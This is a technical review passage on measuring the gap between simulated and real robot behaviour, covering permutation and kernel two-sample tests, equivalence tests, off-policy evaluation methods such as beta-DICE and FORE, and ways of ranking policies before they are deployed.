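*Robots that learn to evaluate models of collective behavior* (Hocke, Gerken and colleagues, 2026) applied a permutation test to simulated fish. A robot under a tank moved a 3D-printed guppy with a magnet, and a policy steered it to lead a live guppy back and forth between two goals. The researchers trained a separate policy against each of four models of fish behaviour, then ran each policy for 18 trials in simulation and 18 with live guppies. Each trial lasted 15 minutes.

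For each policy, they computed the Wasserstein distance between the distributions of goals reached per trial in simulation and in reality, and shuffled the trial labels 100,000 times. They also calculated *bootstrap* intervals by repeatedly sampling the recorded trials with replacement and recomputing the distance.

| Fish model used in training | Total goals, simulated | Total goals, live | Distance (goals per trial) | 95% interval |
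|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always swims towards the robot | 1,087 | 177 | 51.3 | 44.5 to 56.6 |
| Rules based on distance zones | 733 | 104 | 34.9 | 31.3 to 37.9 |
| Rules based on social forces | 917 | 378 | 29.9 | 21.2 to 38.6 |
| Neural network trained on guppies | 212 | 232 | 7.8 | 5.3 to 11.0 |

The difference was significant for every policy, with p below 0.01. The neural network averaged 11.8 goals per trial in simulation, close to the 12.9 it averaged in reality. The distance was much larger than this difference of 1.1 because the live guppies varied far more than the simulated ones. A tester who compared only the average scores would have missed this greater variation.

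The bootstrap intervals can't replace the permutation test. Resampled distances are nearly always positive, so an interval will exclude zero even if the two distributions are the same. In simulations by Hocke and colleagues, the distance was as high as 1.22 goals even when each policy ran with the fish model it had trained on, which they attribute to resampling. This is a noise floor for simulated fish, and the floor for live guppies is probably higher because they vary more.

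The researchers also compared quantities such as the fish's speed and its distance from the robot, which cameras recorded 25 times a second. They didn't pool the 22,500 readings from each trial, because those readings are correlated. Instead, they paired each simulated trial with each real one, computed a distance between the two trials in each of the 324 pairs, and took the median. They then resampled whole trials to get an interval. This gives a sound ranking of the four models. However, they used permutation tests only for the number of goals, and didn't report the same distances between pairs of real trials. For the other quantities, a reader can't tell whether the best model differs from live guppies by more than the guppies differ from one another.

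### Waiting between samples

Solowjow and colleagues instead discard rows until the remaining ones are nearly independent, then apply a standard test based on MMD.

Their method assumes that both systems are stationary and ergodic. *Stationary* means that the distribution of states doesn't change over time, so the tester has to cut the start-up from each run, and the method doesn't suit runs that end in a fall. *Ergodic* means that every long run visits the states in the same proportions. The steps are:

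1. Collect many independent rollouts. From each, take the state at one moment and the state a steps later.
2. Measure how strongly the earlier and later states depend on each other across the rollouts. The measure, the *Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion*, is the MMD between the distribution of the actual pairs and the distribution the pairs would have if the two states were independent.
3. Increase a until an independence test no longer detects any dependence. This value is the waiting time a\*.
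4. Use the longer of the two systems' waiting times, and keep one row from each log per waiting time.
5. Compute the MMD between the remaining rows. Conclude that the systems differ if it exceeds the value that equal distributions would exceed only 5% of the time.

In one experiment, 35 people walked on a treadmill with motion sensors on their shoes, once normally and once with a brace that locked the left knee. The dependence between readings had mostly disappeared after about five footsteps. The researchers kept one reading every 4 seconds (400 time steps of 0.01 seconds), which left 25 readings per recording. A gap of about 6 seconds would have fitted the theory better but left too little data.

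They then gave each recording the label of the other recording with the smallest MMD from it. This was right 95.7% of the time. Two standard classifiers using 19 hand-chosen features did worse, with logistic regression right 92.5% of the time and a support vector machine 86.9%. Part of the advantage may come from having more examples, since the classifiers trained on two-thirds of the recordings while the MMD method could use all the others. The experiment shows that MMD can detect a stiff knee from thinned data, but it doesn't measure how often the test gives false alarms.

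Solowjow and colleagues measured false alarms on the chaotic Lorenz system. When they compared two runs of the same system and left the waiting time between readings, the test wrongly reported a difference in 2.67% of comparisons, within the 5% allowed. When they took 100 readings from a period half as long as a single waiting time, it did so in 51%.

Waiting between rows discards data. If a robot needed the same four-second wait, each four-second rollout would supply only one row. The permutation test uses every row, so it is better for many short rollouts, while the kernel test is better for a few long ones. But estimating the waiting time takes many rollouts, and the walking experiment had 70 recordings. With only five, the independence test would probably miss the dependence even at short gaps, so the estimated wait would be too short. A tester could estimate it in the simulator, where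 many rollouts are easy to collect, and add a margin in case the real robot needs longer.

A very regular gait may have no usable waiting time. Solowjow and colleagues simulated a point moving around a circle in equal steps, and the dependence between its positions never faded. Their procedure finds no waiting time in such a case, so the tester learns that the test doesn't apply.

*A Kernel Conditional Two-Sample Test* (Massiani, Fiedler, Solowjow and colleagues, 2025) introduces a test that doesn't need independent samples. It compares the two systems' distributions of the next state given the current one, so it can detect a difference in dynamics but doesn't compare how often the systems visit each state.

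### Why finding no difference doesn't show a match

A p-value above 0.05 may mean that the simulator is accurate or that the tester has too few runs. With three simulated and three real rollouts, the permutation test can't give a p-value below 0.1, so even a very inaccurate simulator would pass. In *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots*, Singh (2026) based some comparisons of neural-network simulators on four independent trajectories, for which the smallest possible p-value was 1/8. Singh sensibly treats every comparison of that size as unresolved.

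To show a match, the tester needs an *equivalence test*, which assumes that the distributions differ by at least a chosen tolerance unless the data give enough evidence to reject that assumption. *Logistic Regression Equivalence* (2023) describes this as moving the burden of proof, and states that the researcher must set the tolerance before collecting data. Having little data makes it harder for a simulator to pass this test, but easier to pass an ordinary test for a difference.

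### A tolerance based on the return

The acceptable loss of return provides a natural tolerance. For rewards between 0 and 1, the loss is at most TV/(1 − γ). If the highest possible return is 100, at γ = 0.99, and the engineer can accept a loss of 2 points, the tolerance is

TV ≤ 2 × (1 − 0.99) = 0.02

If the reward changes smoothly, the same loss also gives a tolerance for the Wasserstein distance. With a reward of 0.1 for each metre per second of speed, that tolerance is 0.2 m/s.

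Liu and Gandy (2026), in *Kernel Tests of Equivalence*, developed a test for MMD that rests on the triangle inequality. The true distance can't exceed the measured distance plus the distance of each sample from its own true distribution. Total variation with fixed bins also obeys this inequality, so the tester can adapt the method:

1. Measure the total variation between the simulated and real rollouts.
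2. Draw a new set of real rollouts at random from the recorded ones, with repeats allowed, and measure its distance from the original set. Do the same for the simulated rollouts, and add the two distances.
3. Repeat this several thousand times and take the 95th percentile of the sums as the allowance for error.
4. Declare a match if the measured distance plus the allowance is below 0.02.

This version resamples whole rollouts because Liu and Gandy assume independent samples. It needs a fair number of rollouts, since a handful is too few to estimate how much the robot's behavior varies. In Liu and Gandy's experiments, the bootstrap test's rate of falsely declaring a match stayed within the 5% limit. A simpler test based on the normal distribution exceeded that limit when the tolerance was small.

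They also suggest choosing the tolerance from the data, by taking the smallest one at which a perfect match would pass with a given probability. This is useful if there is no other basis for a choice, but it makes the standard looser when there is less data. A tolerance based on the return doesn't depend on the number of runs.

With a tolerance of 0.02 and 20 equally likely bins, the tester needs roughly 40,000 independent real samples for an even chance of passing, even if the simulator is perfect and simulated data are unlimited. If each sample takes 99 steps at 50 Hz, that is about 22 hours of walking. If the tester records only whether the robot is down, which might be true 5% of the time, this falls to about half an hour, but the result then applies only to rewards determined by whether the robot is down.

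If only one reward function matters, the tester can apply an equivalence test directly to the return. The simulator passes if the 90% confidence interval for the difference between simulated and real returns lies entirely between −2 and 2 points. If the real return varies between runs with a standard deviation of 4 points, a perfect simulator has about an 80% chance of passing with 35 real runs. This test needs far less data than testing the whole distribution, but the tester must repeat the analysis for any new reward.

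### When a harmless difference is significant

Liu and Gandy note that no model is exactly right, so an ordinary test will always reject it if the sample is large enough. Suppose the simulated robot stumbles 5.0% of the time and the real one 5.1%. With a million independent samples from each, the p-value would be about 0.001, yet the total variation is only 0.001 and the loss of return is at most 0.1 points out of 100.

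A single robot would have to walk for about 23 days to supply a million independent samples at 99 steps each, so a misleadingly small p-value in a hardware test more likely comes from counting correlated rows as independent. A fleet of vehicles that logs data every day could easily collect enough independent samples to produce a misleadingly small p-value without that mistake.

By the triangle inequality, the true distance differs from the measured distance by at most the allowance for error, so the tester can report a range for the true distance and compare it with the tolerance.

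| Measured distance | Allowance for error | Range for the true distance | Conclusion with a tolerance of 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.010 | 0.005 | 0.005 to 0.015 | Different, but within the tolerance |
| 0.030 | 0.020 | 0.010 to 0.050 | Undecided, so more runs are necessary |
| 0.050 | 0.020 | 0.030 to 0.070 | Different by more than the tolerance |

*Testing Imprecise Hypotheses* (Kania, Manole and colleagues, 2025) studies tests that reject a model only if it is wrong by more than a tolerance. One example is particle physics, where researchers compare collider data with simulations they know to be slightly wrong. Testing with a tolerance takes more data than testing for any difference at all. For a distribution over 16 bins, the theory described in the paper implies that it takes roughly four times as much data once the tolerance is about as large as the error in estimating the distance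 between the model and the true distribution.

A distance below the tolerance doesn't rule out rare unsafe events, which can occupy far less than 2% of the robot's time.

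## Estimating real visitation before the policy is deployed

All the comparisons so far require real rollouts of the policy being tested, which is a problem for a tester still deciding whether to run it at all. *Post-Convergence Sim-to-Real Policy Transfer* (2025) points out that real experiments can be costly, unsafe and unpredictable. Testing many candidates is also slow. Leibovich, Jacob and colleagues (2021), in *Validate on Sim, Detect on Real*, needed 60 to 75 minutes of robot time to evaluate one grasping policy, and they note that a project can easily produce hundreds of policies.

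Many teams already have logs of the same machine being operated by an earlier policy, a script or a person with a remote control. *Off-policy evaluation* uses such a log to estimate how a new policy would perform. This works because the next state depends on the current state and action, but not on which policy chose the action. If the log records what happened when the robot took a long stride on a wet floor, it can be used to predict what would happen under any policy that took the same stride there.

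### Reweighting an old log

Let μ_log(s, a) be the share of logged steps in which the robot was in state s and took action a. The new policy would visit the same pairs with different frequencies, μ_real(s, a). Weighting each logged step by the ratio of the two corrects for this:

(1 − γ) J_real = average over logged steps of [ μ_real(s, a) / μ_log(s, a) ] × r(s, a)

An older method instead weights whole rollouts, multiplying the ratios of the two policies' action probabilities at every step. If the new policy is 1.1 times as likely as the old one to choose each recorded action, a 200-step rollout has a weight of 1.1²⁰⁰, or about 190 million, so a few rollouts can determine the whole estimate. Weighting individual steps avoids this multiplication, but the tester has no samples from μ_real and so can't learn the ratio it needs by comparing two sets of samples.

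### Splitting the ratio in two

Katdare and colleagues get around this problem by bringing in the simulator. Their method, β-DICE, writes the ratio as a product:

μ_real / μ_log = (μ_sim / μ_log) × (μ_real / μ_sim) = β × w

The factor β can be large, because the new policy may behave very differently from the old one. But testers have samples from both μ_sim and μ_log, so they can learn β directly with the density-ratio method described earlier. They have to infer w indirectly, but w is easier to estimate if the simulator is good, because it is then close to 1 everywhere.

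The *flow equation*, a general form of the balance equation for visitation, determines w. For any function q(s, a),

E over real visits of [ q(s, a) − γ q(s′, a′) ] = (1 − γ) E over starts of q(s₀, a₀)

Here a′ is the action the new policy would choose in the next state s′. If q is 1 for one state and 0 elsewhere, the equation means that visits to that state equal starts there plus arrivals from other states. Replacing the real visits with weighted logged steps gives

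average over logged steps of β w [ q(s, a) − γ q(s′, a′) ] = (1 − γ) × average over starts of q(s₀, a₀)

Only w is unknown, and the true w satisfies the equation for every q. The procedure is therefore:

1. Run the new policy in the simulator and record the states and actions.
2. Learn β from the simulated and logged samples.
3. Feed each logged next state to the new policy to find a′. The robot doesn't have to move.
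4. Search for the w that makes the largest violation of the equation, over a chosen class of functions q, as small as possible.
5. Average w × r over the simulated steps and divide by 1 − γ to estimate the real return.

The same w also gives the total variation between μ_sim and μ_real, through the density-ratio formula given earlier.

### An example with long and short strides

Suppose the robot from the earlier example, whose states are upright, stumbling and fallen, can take long or short strides when upright. The new policy always takes long ones. An old policy took each kind half the time on the real floor, and in its log 20% of long strides and 4% of short strides led to a stumble. In the simulator, 10% of long strides lead to a stumble. The other probabilities are the same as before, and γ is 0.9.

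| State and action | Old policy's log | New policy in simulator | β | w |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upright, long stride | 0.415 | 0.854 | 2.06 | 0.87 |
| Upright, short stride | 0.415 | 0 | 0 | not needed |
| Stumbling | 0.090 | 0.077 | 0.86 | 1.75 |
| Fallen | 0.081 | 0.069 | 0.86 | 1.75 |

The flow equation for stumbling is 0.077 w(stumbling) = 0.9 × 0.2 × 0.854 w(upright), so w is twice as large for stumbling as for upright. The equation for fallen shows that w is the same for fallen as for stumbling. Because the reweighted shares must add up to one, w is 0.87 for upright and 1.75 for stumbling and fallen.

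With one point per upright step, the estimated real return is 7.45, compared with 8.54 in the simulator, and the estimated total variation is 0.11. Both estimates match the values calculated earlier from the real floor's probabilities, although the new policy never ran there. The log only needed enough long strides to estimate how often they end in a stumble.

When the signals are continuous, neural networks represent β, w and q. Training two of these networks against each other makes the results vary a lot from run to run, which Katdare and colleagues list as a limitation.

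### How accurate β-DICE was

Katdare and colleagues first used an altered simulator as a stand-in for reality. They added random moves to Taxi, a small grid game, and changed the gravity in Cartpole, the length of the arm's links in Reacher and the maximum torque in Half-Cheetah, a running task. Performance estimates from the unaltered simulator were typically wrong by 9% to 45%. They then tested a real Kinova robot arm.

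The table gives the base-10 logarithm of the mean squared error, so a difference of 1 is a tenfold difference in that error. GenDICE, GradientDICE and DualDICE are competing estimators that use only the logged data.

| Estimator | Taxi | Cartpole | Reacher | Half-Cheetah | Kinova arm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulator alone | −0.19 | −2.58 | −1.09 | 1.18 | −3.96 |
| β-DICE | −1.60 | −4.19 | −4.08 | −3.42 | −4.38 |
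| GenDICE | −0.13 | −2.84 | −2.61 | −2.96 | −3.48 |
| GradientDICE | −0.59 | −1.45 | −3.17 | −2.16 | −3.49 |
| DualDICE | −0.48 | −0.99 | −2.88 | −2.12 | −3.48 |

β-DICE had the smallest error in every test. On the Kinova arm, its mean squared error was 62% lower than that of the simulator alone, which came second. The rivals' errors were about three times the simulator's, so on this robot the log helped only in combination with the simulator.

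The arm was a fairly easy case. Users had moved it around by remote control, and the researchers made sure the log covered its workspace well. The policy under test was a PID controller, a simple hand-designed rule for moving the arm to a target, and the results are averages over ten locations. A neural network that controls a legged robot would be a much harder test. In the simulated tasks, the error grew as the simulator became less accurate, especially once the altered setting differed by more than 60%. The error also grew when the old and new policies were less alike.

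### Newer ways to estimate the ratio

A more recent method, FORE, does away with the search for the worst q. van der Laan and Kallus (2026), in *Fitted Occupancy-Ratio Evaluation without Bellman Completeness*, apply the balance equation repeatedly to the log:

1. Give every logged step a weight of 1.
2. Collect the logged next states, paired with the new policy's actions, and weight them by γ times the current weights. Add start states with a total weight of 1 − γ.
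3. Fit new weights that make the log resemble this mixture as closely as possible.
4. Repeat from step 2 until the weights settle.

If the fitted functions can represent the true ratio and data is unlimited, each round multiplies the remaining KL divergence by γ or less. At γ = 0.99, about 460 rounds are enough to reduce it a hundredfold.

FORE doesn't use a simulator, but a tester can combine its result with β. If ω is FORE's estimate of μ_real/μ_log, the total variation between simulation and reality is half the average of |ω − β| over the logged steps, provided that the log covers both the states visited in simulation and those visited in reality.

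In a simulated test with 10,000 logged transitions, FORE estimated the ratio more accurately than DualDICE and minimax weight learning. But minimax weight learning predicted the policy's return best, with a typical error of 0.32, compared with 0.43 for FORE and 0.54 for DualDICE. A more accurate ratio therefore doesn't guarantee a more accurate estimate of the return, because errors in the ratio can cancel for a particular reward. For comparing visitation, the accuracy of the ratio matters more than the accuracy of the return estimate.

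A follow-up paper, *Bellman Calibration for Marginalized Importance Weighting in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (van der Laan and Kallus, 2026), introduces a correction for ratios that have the right order but the wrong size. If an estimator gives a group of state-action pairs a ratio of 3, one application of the balance equation should also give them 3 on average. The correction adjusts the estimates until this holds, without changing their order. Across four estimators on D4RL, a standard collection of logs from simulated robots, it cut the mean error in estimated performance from 2.99 to 0.71. But it more than doubled FORE's error, from 0.465 to 1.03, so a tester shouldn't apply it automatically.

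*STITCH-OPE* (2025) generates rollouts instead of weights. It trains a diffusion model on short stretches of logged motion, then joins the stretches the model generates into long rollouts that follow the new policy. A tester could compare the states in these rollouts with simulated ones using any of the usual distances, but errors in the generated motion would count as differences between simulation and reality.

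### Ranking policies by how unusual real images look

Choosing the best of several policies is easier than estimating visitation, because it requires only the right order. Leibovich and colleagues trained 60 policies to pick up a 4 cm cube using camera images. They used 20 kinds of domain randomization, mostly of textures and lighting, with three training runs each. Their method scores each policy as follows:

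1. Run the policy 2,000 times in versions of the simulator that it did not train on, and record its performance.
2. Record the activity of one layer of the policy's network on images from its training simulator, and fit a Gaussian mixture model (a sum of bell-shaped distributions) to this activity.
3. Feed 100 real images to the network and compute how likely the resulting activity is under the model. A low likelihood means that the images are unusual for this network.
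4. Rescale the performance and likelihood scores so that each runs from 0 to 1 across the policies, and multiply them.

The real images came from 64 grasps by a scripted policy, so none of the 60 policies had to run on the robot. To check the rankings, the researchers then tested every policy in two rounds of 49 real grasps, which took about 130 robot-hours. Success rates ranged from 0% to 92%.

The comparison covered 225 combinations of network layer, mixture size, simulated test and measure of success. The combined score ranked the policies better than simulation alone in 87% of them. All the combinations used the same 60 policies and the same task, so they provide far fewer than 225 independent confirmations. The benefit also depended on the simulated test. *Rank correlation*, which measures how closely two orderings agree, improved by an average of 53% when the test had no randomization,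 but only 5% with heavy randomization. A team could get much of the benefit by randomizing its simulated test more heavily.

The likelihood score uses the same two kinds of data as β, comparing simulated observations with logged real ones. It can detect unfamiliar lighting, but a single image reveals little about friction or motor strength. The score may also be low because the scripted policy reached poses that the trained policy never visits. This probably mattered little for the grasping task, because using only the first image of each grasp gave similar results.

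### Scoring policies with a dynamics model

A wrong physics engine is easier to detect from sequences of states and actions than from single images. In *Predicting Sim-to-Real Transfer of RL Policies with Probabilistic Dynamics Models* (2020), Zhang, Plappert and Zaremba trained a second network alongside each policy, in the same randomized simulator, to predict how the state would change at the next step. Their *transfer metric* is the average negative log-likelihood that this network assigns to the state changes in a fixed set of real recordings, so lower is better.

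The metric was tested on a robotic hand that turned a block to match a series of target orientations. The recordings were about 500 trajectories, each 20 to 3,000 steps long. In one training run, the metric fell from 80.7 to 61.6 and then to 59.4, while the average number of successful rotations rose from 1.55 to 3.35 and then to 3.95. In another run, further training raised the metric from 59.0 to 63.0, and the average number of successful rotations fell from 3.15 to 2.55. That drop in rotations could easily be due to chance (p = 0.43).

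The paper gives no correlations for the real hand, but its figures imply the following.

| Policies | Number | Correlation between metric and successful rotations |
|---|---|---|
| Block policies from three new training runs | 8 | −0.92 |
| Existing block policies trained with the SAC algorithm | 5 | −0.77 |
| Existing block policies trained with the PPO algorithm | 3 | −0.51 |
| Existing Rubik's cube policies | 3 | −0.96 |

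The paper reports an R² of −0.99 for nine simulated environments. The R² of a fitted straight line can't be negative, so this must be the correlation coefficient itself.

The metric is better at separating bad policies from good ones than at identifying the best one. Among the five SAC policies, the one with the lowest metric, 55.4, averaged 17.3 rotations. The best policy averaged 30.7 rotations with a metric of 59.4, while another policy averaged 16.5 with a metric of 59.5.

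The transfer metric measures one-step prediction errors in the recorded states rather than visitation, so it doesn't account for how errors build up over a rollout or how well the policy corrects them.

### Running the policy in a learned simulator

More recent work uses real recordings to train *world models*, networks that predict the next camera images from the robot's actions. A policy can then run inside the model, and the states it reaches there estimate its real visitation. Published tests have mostly compared success scores rather than visited states.

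*RLVR-World* (2025) ran four versions of robot policies on six drawer-opening and drawer-closing tasks. Its world models predicted real success rates more closely than hand-built simulators did. *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation* (2026) found that scores in its model correlated strongly with scores on the real robot across four tasks, although the model's scores were slightly too high on three of them.

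*DreamFAR* (2026) also gave scores that were too high. Its scores had a correlation of 0.71 with real performance, but there were only six combinations of policy and task. If those six points were independent, the 95% confidence interval would run from about −0.24 to 0.97, so the result is compatible with no correlation.

*AnyRank* (2026) reports less consistent results from a larger evaluation by the Toyota Research Institute. Correlations between simulated and real performance ranged from −0.55 to 0.997 across six experiments. The paper concludes that existing simulators and video world models predict real performance only weakly when starting conditions vary widely.

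A simulator built from logs may also be less accurate for a new policy than for the one that produced them. *Forecasting from Counterfactual Simulator Rollouts* (2026) simulated a company's current policy for all its products and compared the results with historical records. The results matched the records better for products that had operated under that policy than for those under an older one. This is only weak evidence of simulator error, because the older policy would have produced different outcomes even if the simulator were accurate.

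### What the log has to cover

Suppose the old policy in the stride example had taken only short strides. Its log would contain no data on how often long strides lead to a stumble, so it would be equally consistent with a real probability of 10% or 40%. Any estimate for the new policy would depend on the simulator or on a neural network's extrapolation.

The *coverage condition* excludes such cases by requiring μ_log(s, a) to be above zero wherever μ_real(s, a) is. For FORE, van der Laan and Kallus use a sufficient condition for this, which is that the log covers every state-action pair the new policy could start with or reach one step after a logged pair. The ranking methods have the same limitation, because real images or trajectories can't reveal problems in situations they don't include. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) concludes that off-policy evaluation can help to select policies but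 can't validate behaviour that the logged data don't support.

Sparse coverage is nearly as bad as no coverage. Suppose two policies control twelve joints and both spread their commands evenly, but the new policy uses only half of the old one's range at each joint. The ratio is then 2¹², or 4,096, so only about 3 of 12,800 logged steps would contain an action that the new policy might take. Katdare and colleagues got their best results by limiting β to values between 0 and 10. An upper limit of 10 would be far too low in this case, and the output would not show the problem. Their bound on the error also grows with the largest true value of β.

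A useful check is the effective sample size of the weights, which is the square of their sum divided by the sum of their squares. It is small if a few steps carry most of the weight. In the D4RL tests, the calibration method of van der Laan and Kallus cut the error by 81% where the effective sample size was at least half the number of logged steps, but increased it by 17% where the effective sample size was less than a tenth of that number.

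A version of FORE deals with missing coverage by counting only the visits before the new policy first reaches a state and action that the log doesn't cover. A classifier learns where the covered region ends. Let m be the share of discounted visits that remain, and J_cov the return collected during them. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, then

J_cov ≤ J_real ≤ J_cov + (1 − m)/(1 − γ)

With γ = 0.99, if J_cov is 70 and m is 0.9, the real return is between 70 and 80. If every rollout left the covered region at step 100, m would be 0.63 and the range would be 37 points wide.

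The same reasoning gives a range for the visitation distance. The tester computes half the summed absolute difference between μ_sim and the covered part of μ_real, and the true total variation distance is within (1 − m)/2 of the result. With m = 0.9, the margin is 0.05 either way.

In a simulated test with 10,000 transitions and incomplete coverage, this version had a median error of 0.03 in the ratio for the covered visits, compared with 1.15 for ordinary FORE. However, if the classifier misclassifies an unfamiliar state as covered, the true return can fall outside the limits.

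If the range is too wide to be useful, the tester needs new real data, and simulation can reduce the amount required. Badithela and colleagues pair a few real trials of the new policy with simulated trials from the same starting conditions, and use the differences to correct the average of many more simulated trials. For example, if 1,000 simulated runs average 85 points, and ten paired runs average 84 in simulation and 78 in reality, the corrected estimate is 79. The same arithmetic works for the share of time spent stumbling. The method needed 20% to 25% fewer hardware trials. *Simulation-aided Reinforcement Learning with Control Variates* (2026) uses a similar correction during training, so that simulated data can contribute to each policy update without adding the simulator's bias.

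## How well visitation distance predicts transfer

A tester could use a visitation distance to predict how much return a policy will lose on the real robot, to choose between policies, or to choose between simulators. Evidence for one use doesn't necessarily support the others. No large study has correlated visitation distance with real return across many policies, so support for all three uses comes from theory and a few small or indirect experiments.

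### Why a small distance doesn't mean a good policy

A policy that keeps the robot still would probably visit almost the same states in simulation and in reality, but it would earn very little reward. To rank policies, the tester therefore has to combine the visitation distance with the simulated return.

Suppose γ is 0.99 and rewards lie between 0 and 1. Policy A earns 90 points in simulation and has a total variation distance of 0.05, so its real return is between 85 and 95. Policy B earns 70 points and has a distance of 0.01, so its real return is between 69 and 71. B has the smaller distance, but A is certain to do better in reality. If A earned only 73 points in simulation, its real return would be between 68 and 78, and either policy could be better.

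These ranges are often too cautious, because the same simulator errors may affect both policies. If a simulator underestimates every policy's return by 20 points, it still ranks the policies correctly. *World Models Need Not Be Right to Rank Policies Right* (Ariq and Ahmad, 2026) shows that the error in the simulated difference between two policies equals the difference between their performance gaps, where a gap is negative if the policy does worse in reality than in simulation.

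They also derive a limit on this error. For each state and action, let the one-step error be the error in the reward plus the error in expected future return that comes from predicting the wrong next state. If this error stays within ε of a common pattern c(s, a) for both policies, then

error in the difference ≤ [ 2ε + span(c) × TV(μ_A, μ_B) ] / (1 − γ)

Here span(c) is the largest value of c minus the smallest, and μ_A and μ_B are the two policies' visitation distributions in reality. The total variation compares two policies in one environment, rather than one policy in two environments. Shared errors are most likely to cancel when the policies visit similar states.

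Ariq and Ahmad tested 45 policies on each of two simulated tasks, a running cheetah and a two-legged walker. The ordinary simulator stood in for reality, and a neural network trained on its data served as the imperfect simulator. The network ordered about 98% of policy pairs correctly on the running task and about 90% on the walking task. On the walking task, it reversed 4.4% of pairs from the same training run, compared with 19.1% of pairs from runs with different random seeds. But on the running task, errors cancelled slightly less well for policies from the same run.

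The ranking became less reliable once training continued inside the network. After 500 more training steps there, ten policies per task lost an average of 22 points of return on the running task and 29 on the walking task, while the network predicted losses of only 5 and 17. One policy's return fell from 329 to 150 while its predicted return rose from 372 to 373.

*General Characterization of Agents by States they Visit* (2020) compares policies within a single environment, correlating the distance between the states two policies visit with the difference between their returns. Such a correlation shows that the distance can detect differences in behaviour, but not that it can predict how a policy will behave on a real robot.

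### Ranking walking policies by their worst case

In *Post-Convergence Sim-to-Real Policy Transfer*, Khor and Weng try to rank policies using the states each policy visits in simulation. Training rewards usually rise, level off and then fluctuate for thousands of rounds, which leaves engineers with many saved policies that have similar rewards. They often choose among these by trying several on the robot.

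The method starts with q(s), the share of time a policy spends in each state in the simulator. It then looks for the distribution ρ(s) that gives the lowest average reward while satisfying

Σₛ ρ(s)²/q(s) − 1 ≤ k

The left side is zero when ρ equals q and grows as the two distributions become more different. It is at least KL(ρ ‖ q), so the KL divergence is also at most k, which the tester chooses. The policy's score is its average reward under ρ.

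For small k, the score has a simple form:

score = average reward − √k × standard deviation of the reward

This is because the weights ρ(s)/q(s) have a standard deviation of at most √k, and the change in the average reward is the covariance between the weights and the reward. For larger k, the formula would make some weights negative, so the method sets them to zero and concentrates the weight on the worst states. For any k, it could put all the weight on the worst 1/(1 + k) of the time steps, so the score is no higher than the average reward over those steps, which are the worst 29% at k = 2.5 and the worst 14% at k = 6.

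The method thus favours policies whose bad moments are mild, which makes sense for a robot that can fall. But it uses no real data, and k is a guess about how far reality might be from the simulator, so the method doesn't test whether a measured distance predicts transfer.

Khor and Weng trained policies for Unitree's G1 humanoid robot in two runs. They tested 13 of the saved policies on the robot as it stepped in place, and another five as it walked over foam pads, baseballs and frisbees. They also ran the policies in a different simulator from the one used for training. That simulator didn't contain the foam or the baseballs, so they imitated the rough ground by pushing the simulated ankles and feet with forces of up to 20 newtons.

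The main reward had terms for an upright torso, steady torso rotation, moderate joint and hip angles, low joint speeds, and staying up. It left out the position and velocity of the pelvis, which the real robot can't measure directly. A second reward, for stability, used only the two torso terms. The table gives the rank correlation between each ranking and the real one, where 1 is a perfect match and −1 is the reverse order.

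| Score used for the ranking | 13 policies stepping in place, main reward | 5 policies on rough ground, stability reward |
|---|---|---|
| Reward during training | Below 0 | Not reported |
| Simulation without pushes | Below 0.25 | −0.3 |
| Simulation with an attacker trained to disturb the robot | Below 0.25 | Not reported |
| Simulation with pushes | Not reported | −0.3 |
| Worst case, based on simulation without pushes | Up to 0.55 | 0.3 |
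| Worst case, based on simulation with pushes | Not reported | Up to 0.9 |

When Khor and Weng used the main reward for the five policies on rough ground, the simulation with pushes already ranked them perfectly. The worst-case scores gave the same order.

The improvements are promising but uncertain. With 13 policies, a correlation of 0.55 has a p-value of about 0.05 even if the tester chose k in advance, but 0.55 was the best result over a range of k, at k = 2.5. With five policies, a random order has a 4% chance of reaching a correlation of 0.9 and a 34% chance of reaching 0.3. Khor and Weng acknowledge that finding the best k is difficult. It would be fairer to choose k using one group of policies and test it on another.

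The results also give little evidence that a closer match between the states visited in simulation and in reality means better ranking. Khor and Weng note that reweighting didn't necessarily move the simulated distribution closer to the real one. In their plots of a hip joint, the simulation with pushes produced wide, irregular motion that looked less like the robot's motion on rough ground than the simulation without pushes did. Yet worst-case scores based on the simulation with pushes gave the better ranking.

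### Why the theorem fails

Khor and Weng also present a theorem that the worst-case score is at least as likely as the simulated average to put two policies in the right order, for any k and however inaccurate the simulator is. In the proof, they argue that reweighting reduces the variance of the reward, so the reweighted average is closer to the real one, and the order is therefore more likely to be right.

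Reweighting can increase the variance. Suppose the reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure, and a policy succeeds 90% of the time in simulation. With k = 0.44, reweighting lowers the success rate to 70% in the worst case. The variance of the reward is p(1 − p), where p is the success rate, so it rises from 0.09 to 0.21.

The rest of the proof would be wrong even if the variance did decrease. It uses the variance to set an upper limit on the error in the average, but lowering that limit doesn't by itself reduce the actual error. If the simulator underestimates a policy, reweighting makes the estimate worse. The proof then shows that the difference between two scores varies less around its average, which doesn't help if that average has the wrong sign.

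A perfect simulator gives a counterexample to the theorem. Policy A earns 1.0 on half of its steps and 0.6 on the other half, for an average of 0.80. Policy B earns 0.83 on half and 0.73 on the other half, for an average of 0.78. The simulated averages correctly rank A first. With k = 0.25, the worst case gives three-quarters of the weight to the lower reward, so A scores 0.70 and B scores 0.755, and the worst-case score always incorrectly ranks B first.

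The method may still be useful when simulators tend to fail to show the dangers of erratic policies. But only experiments can show how often that happens, and so far results cover just 18 policies on one type of robot.

### A mismatch in ultrasound images

*Task-Relevant Feature-Dynamics Fidelity* (Qian, Luo and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to directly testing whether distance predicts success on a real robot, in this case a medical one. Its policies learned to move an ultrasound probe to a target view of an artificial abdomen. They trained entirely in simulation, so they depended on how the simulated image changed as the probe moved.

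The researchers used neural networks to extract features from the images. For probe movements of a given size, they computed a Wasserstein distance between the simulated and real changes in those features. Their measure of mismatch, which they call *sensitivity*, is the fastest rate at which this distance grows with movement size. It compares transitions for a given movement, so it isn't a visitation distance, but it should detect some of the same faults.

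They built one simulator from real images stored by position. To make it less accurate, they had it return the image from a nearby position instead of the correct one. The error was fixed for each position and was zero at the target. They trained a policy at each of ten error levels and ran each policy 100 times on the robot. The table shows six of the levels.

| Average position error | Sensitivity | Simulated success | Real success | Gap in percentage points |
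|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 mm | 11.0 | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| 5 mm | 18.1 | 100% | 69% | 31 |
| 10 mm | 22.4 | 78% | 11% | 67 |
| 12.5 mm | 24.1 | 77% | 3% | 74 |
| 15 mm | 29.9 | 45% | 4% | 41 |
| 25 mm | 54.8 | 16% | 4% | 12 |

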